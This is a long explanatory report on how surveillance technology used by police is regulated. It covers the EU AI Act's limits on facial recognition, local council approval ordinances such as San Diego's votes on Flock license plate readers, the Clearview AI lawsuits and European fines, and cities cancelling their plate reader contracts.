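Article 5 of the act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data.

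The exceptions apply only in member states that pass their own laws allowing live recognition, and each state can adopt narrower exceptions or none. The EU rule is therefore stricter than Britain's at present, even though its exceptions are wide.

A separate clause forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. The clause is clearly aimed at Clearview AI's business, and it has no exception for police. But the word "untargeted" leaves room for collecting pictures of a particular person, and it is unclear whether the clause stops an officer from searching a database that someone else has built.

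Both prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and the fines since August 2 of that year. A company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face a much smaller risk than its supplier.

The biggest gap is searches of recorded images. Tracol found that police in at least 16 member states already run them. The act treats these searches as high-risk and imposes lighter duties, including approval within 48 hours in many cases. The duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

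In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest's Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Running the software during the march would probably break Article 5 of the EU AI Act, because attending is not one of the crimes for which the article allows live use. But the article does not cover a search of the footage a few days later.

### Do conditions last longer than bans?

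Judging by the state laws, conditions seem to last longer than bans. Virginia replaced its ban and California's expired, while no state on Laperruque's list has dropped its conditions. Conditions also restrict police less, so police have less reason to fight them. But this comparison slightly overstates how durable conditions are. Virginia is on the list because its ban failed, and the laws in Maryland and Montana, like Utah's warrant rule, are too new to pass the five-year test. The bans in San Francisco and Boston are older than the conditional laws in force in Maine, Washington and Massachusetts.

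Critics of conditions worry instead that rules make the technology respectable and so help it spread. Companies' interest in such rules supports this view. Microsoft backed Washington's law, whose sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. Industry lobbyists wanted to use Virginia's replacement law as a model for defeating bans elsewhere. In Britain, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said that clear laws were needed "so the public can have confidence" in the tools, and the government announced the laws alongside its figures for new vans and arrests.

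The ACLU's response to Detroit's facial recognition settlement shows how hard the agreement is to judge. Its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the terms "best-in-the-nation practices" for departments that insist on using the technology, but in the same sentence calls police use in any form "deeply problematic". Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero. The settlement has still brought Detroit closer to zero than the rules it replaced, and possibly closer than some cities with bans, where officers can send their searches elsewhere without reporting them.

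How much police use facial recognition depends heavily on what they must do to meet the conditions. South Wales Police could satisfy the Court of Appeal largely by improving their paperwork, and the use of live facial recognition spread. Detroit detectives need independent evidence against a suspect before they can hold a lineup, and they have almost stopped requesting facial recognition searches.

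## Council approval of police surveillance tools

Facial recognition laws don't restrict police purchases of other surveillance tools. Local oversight ordinances cover most of these tools, from drones to license plate readers, by requiring public notice and council approval before an agency acquires or uses them. These ordinances usually don't ban any technology, although San Francisco included its facial recognition ban in one. Supporters say they turn brief public outrage into regular public votes, while critics say councils approve nearly everything the police request.

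### The steps

San Diego's process is typical. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) lists the steps in order, and the San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) sets out what each document must contain.

1. The department writes a use policy for the tool and presents it at community meetings for the districts where it plans to use it.
2. It writes an impact report that takes in residents' comments. The report must also cover costs, data security, effects on marginalized communities, the alternatives considered, and any abuses or court rulings elsewhere.
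3. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board has 90 days to review both documents and make recommendations.
4. A council committee votes, and then the full council. The council is supposed to approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the policy protects civil rights, and no effective alternative would be cheaper and less intrusive.
5. Every year the department reports how it used the tool, who received the data, what it cost and whether anyone broke the policy. The council can then renew, change or withdraw its approval.

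Most of the protection comes from the use policy, which is legally enforceable. It lists the permitted uses, which job roles have access to the data, how long the data may be kept, the terms for sharing it with other agencies, and the penalties for violations. An ordinary purchase order contains few of these terms.

Residents can sue San Diego for violating the ordinance. But the council capped the legal fees a winning plaintiff can recover at $15,000, according to the San Diego Reader, and few lawyers would take a case against a city for that amount.

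### Oakland's control room

The best-known ordinance grew out of a dispute in Oakland, California, over the Domain Awareness Center. The center began as a federally funded security project for the city's port. By 2013 officials planned to extend it across Oakland and combine street cameras, license plate readers and gunshot detectors in one control room. Opponents packed council meetings, and Edward Snowden's disclosures that summer helped their case. In March 2014 the council confined the center to the port.

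The council also asked a group of residents to write privacy rules for the center. Their work led to a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, and a 2018 Oakland ordinance requires the city to submit surveillance tools to the commission before the council votes on them. The controversy stopped one project and gave the city a procedure for reviewing later ones, which Congress had failed to create when it closed Total Information Awareness.

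In 2016 the ACLU published a model bill, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), that requires council approval of police surveillance tools. In a 2023 law review article, *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Vincent Southerland counted more than 20 places that had enacted a version of it.

### Three evaluations

The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler compared 14 of the local laws with the ACLU's model and looked for signs that cities were carrying them out. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, reported how many contained each of the main provisions:

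| Provision | Laws, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Annual reports on police use | 14 |
| Power to approve or reject purchases | 13 |
| Control over equipment from federal programs | 10 |
| Some right for residents to sue | 8 |
| Ban on nondisclosure agreements with suppliers | 3 |

Six of the laws gave residents no way to enforce them. According to council minutes, the right to sue was often among the most contested provisions. Companies have used nondisclosure agreements to keep information about their tools out of court, but a city council can refuse to sign one. Only Oakland, Lawrence in Massachusetts and Yellow Springs in Ohio had banned these agreements.

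Fidler found active oversight in seven places and none in four (Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Palo Alto). Two other laws were too new to judge, and the status of Nashville's was unclear from public documents. The four inactive places tended to be smaller than the active ones, and their police may have bought nothing that needed a vote. Three of the active places had not yet gone beyond reporting. New York City's law required only reports because its council could not demand more.

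*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) reviews the ordinances of 14 local governments and of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. The ordinances of BART, Berkeley, Davis and Oakland all required purchase approval, annual reports and use policies, and included a right to sue. Of those four, only Oakland's also banned nondisclosure agreements. Early reports seemed to be giving the public a better idea of what surveillance tools police owned, but many of the laws had hardly begun to operate.

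Both reviews were early and mostly measured whether the procedure existed and was running. Southerland examined whether it stopped any surveillance tools, using public records, press reports and conversations with people who carry out the laws. The article focuses on the few places with an independent advisory body, where community control should be strongest. Apart from bans on particular technologies, Southerland found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping police surveillance tools.

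Southerland also takes seriously the criticism that these laws make matters worse. Once a tool has been through meetings, a board and a vote, police can answer any later complaint by saying that the public has already had its say. Southerland wants to abolish police surveillance technology, which goes much further than most councils intend, but still concludes that campaigners should use the laws, partly because they force police departments to release information.

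### Lawsuits in Oakland and San Francisco

The right to sue has done less than its supporters hoped. In 2021, Brian Hofer sued Oakland over its police department's use of license plate readers. Hofer chaired the city's privacy commission at the time, and few other residents would have known the rules well enough to spot a violation.

The ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* says the police department has resisted the city's 2019 ordinance since it passed. During the protests after George Floyd's murder, police watched live video from hundreds of cameras belonging to a business district around Union Square without asking the Board of Supervisors for approval. Three activists sued in October 2020 with help from the ACLU and the EFF.

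In February 2022 a trial judge ruled for the city. The ordinance let departments keep using technology they already had until the board considered it, and police had used the same cameras once before, during the 2019 Pride weekend. The clause was meant to spare the city from shutting off all its existing technology at once, but it also allowed the kind of surveillance that many supporters of the ordinance feared most.

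That September the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch private cameras live, with the owner's consent, in a temporary program with conditions. The ordinance was meant to produce public votes like this one. But since 2024 Proposition E has let San Francisco police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they bring a policy to the board, a weaker rule than the advance approval they needed before.

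### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report traffic and free parking spaces. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reports that the city's sustainability department had proposed the lights, and that police took well over a year to realize about 3,000 of them contained cameras. In 2018 police began using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a fleeing man, and prosecutors later used the video to convict the deputy.

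Residents had not known about any of this. Civil rights groups, immigrant organizations and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition, and by late summer 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer had the cameras turned off. But in 2023 the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras, this time with Flock's license plate readers attached.

The San Diego City Council first voted on its surveillance ordinance in November 2020, then waited for labor talks, which did not change the text, according to the City of San Diego's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). In June 2022, after a late request from the police, the council voted 5 to 4 to exempt officers working on federal task forces and to cap legal fees, Voice of San Diego reported. Hofer, who had inside experience with Oakland's ordinance, thought the task force exemption was too narrow to undermine the law. The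 council adopted the ordinance in August 2022.

The ordinance gave departments one year to put all their existing tools through review. Staff found that more than 300 technologies met the definition, StateScoop reported, and in 2023 the council moved the deadline to September 2026. In January 2024 it voted 6 to 2 to narrow the ordinance.

Mayor Todd Gloria, who had pushed for both changes, had a point, since the original definition included Google Maps and email newsletter software. But the exemptions went well beyond office software. According to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024), they also covered fixed cameras that guard city property and a regional police database that US Customs and Border Protection can search. A late amendment exempted software that police use to analyze data from tools already approved or exempt.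 That may prove the most important exemption, because new software can make an ordinary camera much more powerful.

The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that only one police technology had completed the entire process by then. The new network of cameras and plate readers had taken eight months to get through it.

### The plate readers, from approval to removal

The council held its first annual review in December 2025, before an overflowing chamber. Police Chief Scott Wahl said the department had spent months with the privacy board expanding audits and tightening the rules on sharing data. Most speakers were unconvinced, and many feared that federal immigration agents would get the records. The council approved all 54 police technologies. The vote on plate readers was 5 to 3 with one abstention, according to Times of San Diego (2025).

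In April 2026 Axios reported that the San Diego police had quietly signed a further deal with Flock. Two council members had asked the police that month to consider other suppliers. When the privacy board raised a possible contract for Flock Nova, which connects plate data with other personal information, the city attorney said the agreement was only a trial and not a matter for the board, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). An ordinance that requires approval before use gives little protection if it does not cover trials.

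At the same April 30 meeting, speakers urged the board not to be a rubber stamp. The board accepted 53 of the 54 police technologies and unanimously rejected the plate readers until the police fully addressed its recommendations. The board's opinion is only advisory, and the readers stayed in use.

In June, opponents tried to cut the $2 million contract from the city budget. Four of the nine council members supported them, one short of a majority. Councilman Raul Campillo told colleagues that the cameras had caught murderers in his district, according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026).

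Support weakened during the fall. The ACLU's local foundation sued the city in September. In October Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the program, said it was frightening immigrant families, and the budget committee voted to end the contract. On November 12, reporters revealed that police had used the plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. Campillo and another supporter, Marni von Wilpert, changed sides.

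The department replied that this was an authorized use, and that its internal affairs unit had consulted the readers in six misconduct investigations, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). It may have been right, because the ordinance exempts technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees, although the woman was not an employee. The disclosure that finally turned the council against the contract therefore concerned a use that the safeguards had arguably allowed.

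The council president moved the annual review from December to November 16. The council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorization for plate readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras, and it renewed dozens of other tools.

Mayor Gloria said in October that limiting the license plate readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals". But three days before the vote, with enough council members opposed to override a veto, he promised not to veto the decision, and after the vote he pledged to have the cameras off within 24 hours, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). By noon on Tuesday, only two administrators still had access, to shut the system down. Flock confirmed on Friday that it had disconnected its service. The city is having the stored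 data deleted, except for records that police had already saved as evidence, and the cameras are to come down by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026).

### Regular votes or a rubber stamp

There seems to be no national figure for how often councils refuse a tool, but San Diego's record suggests that refusals are rare. The council approved all 54 police technologies in 2025. It dropped two in 2026, keeping about 96 percent if the list was otherwise unchanged.

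That approval rate understates the effect of the reviews. Many of the tools are probably uncontroversial, and police may not propose tools they expect the council to reject. The first review of the plate readers also led to stricter audits and data-sharing rules. Still, the critics are right that the usual result is approval, and it took a national backlash against Flock and a local scandal to produce a different one.

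The council could have ended the contract without the ordinance. It nearly did so in June through the budget, and dozens of other cities have dropped Flock, some without such a law. The ordinance added a required annual vote, so opponents who lost in 2025 did not need to persuade anyone to reopen the subject. It also let the council act four days after the disclosure.

The ordinance should also make the decision harder to reverse quietly. The council withdrew approval for plate readers from any supplier, so police would have to return to the board and the council to get them from another company. Five votes would be enough to bring them back, and Campillo has said he will oppose them until the police show that they can prevent misuse.

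San Diego's ordinance exempts databases that other government agencies control, so the city's officers may still be able to look up plates recorded by a neighboring department's cameras. It is too early to say whether the withdrawal will last. Oakland's ordinance has been in force for eight years, and the city has used it repeatedly. It is a lasting rule about procedure, though it does not limit what the council may approve.

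## Lawsuits and fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells facial recognition searches, got its product into police departments without anyone's approval, partly by offering free trials to individual officers. When the public learned of this in 2020, Illinois and the European Union already had laws that arguably covered what the company was doing, so lawyers and regulators could act without waiting for new legislation.

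### A search engine for faces

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. The company's software copies, or "scrapes", photos from public web pages such as social media profiles and records the geometry of each face as a set of numbers. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), an opinion from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, notes that a search can reveal a person's name, relationships, and political or religious affiliations. Before Clearview, most police systems searched only government photos, such as mugshots and driver's license pictures.

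On January 18, 2020, *The New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's article "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It". Hill reported that Clearview had collected about three billion images, that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it in the past year by the company's count, and that some private businesses were also customers. Hill also asked several officers to run her photo. Company representatives soon phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the media, which showed that Clearview could see whom the police were searching for.

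Twitter, Google and Facebook told Clearview to stop taking photos from their sites, but the company kept its database. Within a week, New Jersey's attorney general told prosecutors to stop using the product, and the story added to the pressure for city bans. Plaintiffs filed the first federal class action even sooner, on January 22, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. They could file that quickly because of a law Illinois had passed twelve years earlier.

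### The Illinois biometric law

Supermarkets in Illinois had tried Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by pressing a finger on a scanner. When the company went bankrupt, customers did not know who would get their fingerprint records, which creditors might treat as an asset to sell. The findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) explain that this was worse than losing a card number because people can replace a Social Security number but not a fingerprint. Few companies collected such data in 2008, so few had a reason to fight the bill. Congress had faced similarly little opposition when it protected video rental records twenty years earlier.

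Under the act, before a private company collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last dealings with the person. Photographs do not count as biometric data under the act, so Clearview's legal problem came from measuring the faces in the pictures it had copied.

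Government agencies are exempt, and so are contractors while they work for an Illinois state or local agency. Clearview could cite that exemption to defend its sales to police, but not its sales to shops.

The act also lets people sue. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees. A court can also order the company to stop. For years, few people sued. In 2019, in a case about an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a person did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. The Seventh Circuit lists some of the settlements that followed: $650 million from Facebook, $100 million from Google, $92 million from TikTok and $35 million from Snap.

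In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation and did not mention Illinois, but its $650 million settlement there probably made the decision easier.

Texas also restricts the commercial use of biometric data, but only its attorney general can sue. No attorney general did so until 2022, more than a decade after the law passed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, then paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. A private right of action matters because it lets people sue even when no official does.

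### How the 2024 amendment cut damages

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each fingerprint scan could be a separate violation of the act. The case involved White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records. White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion. The court said judges could award less and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

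The Illinois legislature passed the amendment by large majorities, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 2, 2024, according to the Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment Into Law* (2024). If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover only once. Repeated disclosures to the same recipient also count as one violation.

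A hypothetical restaurant shows how much this changed. It employs 100 people who each clock in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year, and it never got their written consent.

| | Violations in one year | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment | 50,000 scans | $50 million | $250 million |
| After the amendment | 100 workers | $100,000 | $500,000 |

These are upper limits for unlawful collection alone. If the restaurant also sent the prints to one outside payroll firm, each worker could claim for that too, which would double the post-amendment figures.

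In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the limit to lawsuits already pending when the amendment passed. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the standards of liability. State courts may still disagree, since the Illinois Supreme Court has the last word on Illinois law.

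The amendment removed the most extreme claims but kept the consent rule and the right to sue. It gave Clearview little relief. If the database held the faces of one million Illinois residents, a single $1,000 recovery for each would total $1 billion, more than four times what the company was worth in January 2024.

### The ACLU settlement

The ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. It asked for a change in the company's conduct and no damages. Clearview replied that collecting and analyzing public photos was speech that the First Amendment protects, but in August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties settled in May 2022, on these terms:

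- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database, unless the Illinois law would allow it. This ban is permanent.
- It may not give Illinois state or local agencies access, including the police, for five years.
- It must stop giving free trial accounts to individual officers without their employer's knowledge.
- Illinois residents can upload a photo and ask Clearview to block their face from search results. The company had to spend $50,000 advertising this opt-out.

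An Illinois law had led to a nationwide ban. Clearview generally does not know who the people in its database are or where they live, so it could not easily have offered shops a version without Illinois residents' faces. The settlement still allowed Clearview to sell its matching software without the database, for example to a company that checks customers against photos they have agreed to provide.

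The ban on private customers seems to have held. The Seventh Circuit wrote in July 2026 that Clearview's customers had been only federal and state agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier. Earlier customers included the department store chain Macy's and, according to plaintiffs in the class action, some members of Congress.

The five-year ban on sales to Illinois agencies is weaker. It binds Clearview but not the police, so a department could ask one in a neighboring state to run a search, as Austin detectives did with police in Leander. It also does not cover federal agencies, so an immigration agent in Chicago can in principle run a search that the city's police cannot buy.

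### A stake in the company

The class action combined eleven federal cases and sought money from Clearview, which had little. By October 2021 Clearview's database had grown to about ten billion images, so the class included almost anyone in the country whose face had appeared online. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the company's government contracts had dried up during the litigation, and a large judgment would probably have bankrupted it. Other creditors would then have been paid before the class members.

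Lawyers for the class negotiated a payment equal to 23 percent of Clearview's value as of September 2023. At a January 2024 estimate that valued the company at $225 million, the stake was worth $51.75 million. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold. Otherwise, a retired judge acting for the class could sell the stake or, by September 30, 2027, demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

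Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other claimant would get one. The lawyers' fee was 39.1 percent of the fund, which would have left about $31.5 million for an expected 65,000 to 125,000 claims, or roughly $250 to $485 per claim on average.

All eight original class representatives refused to sign the settlement, and the lawyers replaced them with four others. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, mainly because it did not limit what Clearview could do. Wainer pointed out in *Take It at Face Value* that claimants would profit only if the company whose conduct they had complained about succeeded. On appeal, the states argued that Clearview should at least have to offer an opt-out to everyone in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview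 AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement anyway on March 20, 2025. Two class members, supported by the consumer group Public Citizen, appealed. The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on July 13, 2026.

The judges objected that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share, because every representative came from one of the four favored states. They did not object to the stake itself or to the lack of limits on Clearview. They thought Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its whole business model, and noted that the ACLU settlement had already weakened the class's strongest claims for such limits. The parties can try again with separate representatives and lawyers for the one-share group, and the lower court must then examine Clearview's finances itself.

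More than six years after the first complaint, the class has received nothing from this settlement. The ACLU's suit, which asked for no damages, ended in two years and changed whom Clearview could sell to. Clearview's weak finances help explain both results, because a company with little cash can more easily give up customers than pay a judgment.

The Seventh Circuit also noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The company has adapted to newer state privacy laws, for example by extending its opt-out to California and Virginia. It had not extended the opt-out to New York, its home state, where a biometric privacy bill had passed only the state senate.

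### Fines that nobody has collected

European regulators could act against Clearview without a private lawsuit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organization needs a legal basis to handle personal data and must meet stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify people. In 2021 privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in several countries, and a series of regulators then ruled against it.

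| Country | Decision | Fine | Order | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | January 2021 | None | Delete one complainant's face data | No fine |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete Italians' data | No known payment |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete UK residents' data | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece | No known payment |
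| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France | No known payment |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data | No fine |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued | Stop the violations | No known payment |

Excluding a possible additional Dutch penalty, the EU fines total €95.7 million, more than a third of Clearview's estimated value in 2024.

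Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. Regulators can usually collect a fine from a company's local assets, but Clearview seems to have none in the EU, and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. Clearview did not contest the Dutch regulator's decision, so there was no appeal. The company's chief legal officer called the fine unenforceable, and so far that has been right. In *60 miliard tváří*, a June 2026 article on the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová concluded that the case was testing Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR and that the test was not going well.

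Regulators have had more success with organizations inside their own countries. Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorization. The Dutch regulator warned that any Dutch organization using the service could expect a heavy fine. These threats are credible because a police force cannot move its assets abroad. The EU has since banned untargeted face scraping in the AI Act, but the ban is just as hard to enforce against a company that stays in the United States.

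The Dutch regulator also said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. The Austrian privacy group noyb went further in October 2025 and filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so. Executives can stay out of reach of Austrian prosecutors by staying out of Europe, but this would limit their personal and business travel. The complaint does not oblige prosecutors to bring charges.

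### The British appeal

Britain is the only country in the table where Clearview has fought a fine through several courts, so it offers the best test of the company's legal objection. The dispute so far is about whether the regulator, the Information Commissioner, had any power over Clearview. It has not yet addressed whether Clearview broke the rules.

Britain's version of the GDPR can apply to a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring people's behavior in Britain, but it does not cover some state activities, including national security work. In October 2023 the first tribunal accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain. It still canceled the fine because Clearview served only police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, according to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025). The ACLU settlement may have helped Clearview's case by limiting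 it to government customers.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on October 6, 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the judges accepted three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal and found that selling to foreign police did not put Clearview outside British law. *The Data Brief*, from the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers, explains that immunity protects people who exercise a state's authority but does not cover a company's commercial activities.

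Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the case for October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the questions before the court, based on a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behavior, or whether its work at least relates to monitoring by its customers. If only the second is true, the court must also decide whether the work falls outside British law because the customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails at once if Clearview itself does the monitoring.

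Clearview argues that it does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The concern about its business is plausible because Clearview cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain. It suggests that the deletion order threatens the company far more than the £7.5 million fine.

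If the regulator wins, the case will go back to the first tribunal, which will decide for the first time whether the fine and the order were justified. More than four years after the regulator imposed them, Clearview has not had to pay the fine or comply with the order.

### Canada and Australia

Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, while privacy commissioners were investigating it. In February 2021 the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners concluded that the company had carried out illegal mass surveillance and recommended that it delete Canadians' images. Clearview refused. That December the three provincial commissioners issued binding orders requiring it to do so, but did not fine it.

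Clearview challenged the orders in court. A British Columbia judge upheld that province's order in December 2024. An Alberta judge ruled in May 2025 that the provincial law applied to Clearview, but that the law's narrow exception for publicly available information restricted free expression too much. Clearview had made a similar argument under the First Amendment in Illinois, where it did not stop the case.

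Australia's privacy regulator found in 2021 that Clearview had broken the law by collecting face data without consent. It ordered the company to stop and to delete the Australian images within 90 days. A tribunal largely agreed in 2023, and Clearview dropped its challenge. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that the regulator would not spend more on pursuing the company. The order still stood, but the regulator had no confirmation that Clearview had complied with it.

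### Growth during the litigation

Clearview's database grew from three billion images when the scandal broke in early 2020 to ten billion in October 2021 and more than 60 billion by March 2025, when the National Law Review reported on the class settlement. The company told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches.

Some agencies signed up during the controversy. *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* (Pipitone) reports that the police at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020, the month the ACLU sued. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) cites agency records showing that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before its public notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases.

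Immigration agencies have become more contentious customers. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Clearview a $3.75 million contract, with the stated purposes of identifying victims and offenders in child exploitation cases and people who had assaulted officers. The second purpose worried civil liberties groups because officials could describe a confrontation at a protest as an assault. Customs and Border Protection, which polices the border, bought a year's access for $225,000 in early 2026. These contracts are small by federal standards, but their prices are a poor guide to how many people the agents search for, because Clearview charges for access rather than for each face.

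Clearview's lawyers told Judge Coleman that the company's service had made the FBI three times more effective at searching for victims of online child sexual abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition service, web-scraping preserved with court approval*. The judge accepted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear people who had been wrongly accused.

In September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that takes a photo match and searches the web for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Officers can already do this by hand from the links Clearview provides, but the time it takes limits how many people they will look into.

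### Which conduct changed, and for whom

The clearest change is that private customers in the United States, such as shops, banks and wealthy individuals, have lost general access to the database, and a court order prevents them from regaining it. Retailers were already customers in 2020, so without the Illinois law, store guards might now be able to identify any shopper by name. The court order will count as a lasting rule in May 2027 if it is still in force and Clearview has kept obeying it.

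Clearview is no longer an ordinary supplier to police in Britain, the EU, Canada or Australia. It withdrew from Canada before any order was issued, so investigations can change where a company sells even when nobody collects a fine.

Much less has changed for the people in the photos. Residents of Illinois and a few other states can ask Clearview to hide their faces, but they must first know about the company and send it a picture. Everyone else in the United States has no general right to refuse. Europeans have the strongest legal rights, but Clearview has not followed European orders against scraping and has given no sign of having deleted their faces.

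Most American police and federal agents have lost only Clearview's free trials, and they can now search far more faces than in 2020. The Illinois law was written to regulate companies, not governments, so this is not a failure of the law.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has been in force for 18 years, and courts have applied it many times. The 2024 amendment cut the damages but kept the consent rule. The ban on Clearview's sales to Illinois police ends in May 2027, after which the company can offer them its database again unless the legislature acts first.

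## Cancelled license plate reader contracts

San Diego's council voted on license plate readers every year because an ordinance required it to. Most of the local governments that gave up the cameras in 2025 and 2026 had no such law. They ended contracts early or let them expire, and nearly all of those contracts were with Flock Safety.

### From one camera to a national search

A Flock camera photographs the back of every passing car. Software reads the plate and records it with the car's make, model and color, the time and the place. Police can search by any of these details, so an officer who has only a description of a car can look for it without the plate number.

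The department's settings determine who else can search the record. A department can share its data with agencies it picks, or it can join a statewide or national lookup network. An officer in another state can then enter a plate and a reason and get sightings from every camera open to that officer's agency. The system logs which agency searched and the reason it gave. Flock says each customer has "sole authority" over sharing, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

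A city can leave Flock's national network and still share its license plate data with many other police departments. New Bedford, Massachusetts, had 20 Flock cameras in June 2026. Its police opted out of nationwide sharing in November 2025, but about 125 other departments could still see the city's data, The New Bedford Light (2026) reported. Flagstaff, Arizona, went further, leaving both lookup networks and sharing data with only two local agencies.

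In February 2026 Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. By December it said it reached more than 6,000 communities, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026). Shops and homeowners' associations also buy the cameras. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps license plate readers, had located about 76,000 in February and more than 130,000 in August, although some of that increase must come from volunteers finding older cameras.

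### What turned cities against the cameras

The first big complaint was about immigration enforcement. Researchers, journalists and city officials who read Flock's search logs found that local officers had entered "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for a search. Flock says ICE has no direct access to its system, but an agent doesn't need access if a local officer will run the search. Cities that banned facial recognition have the same problem with searches run on someone else's behalf.

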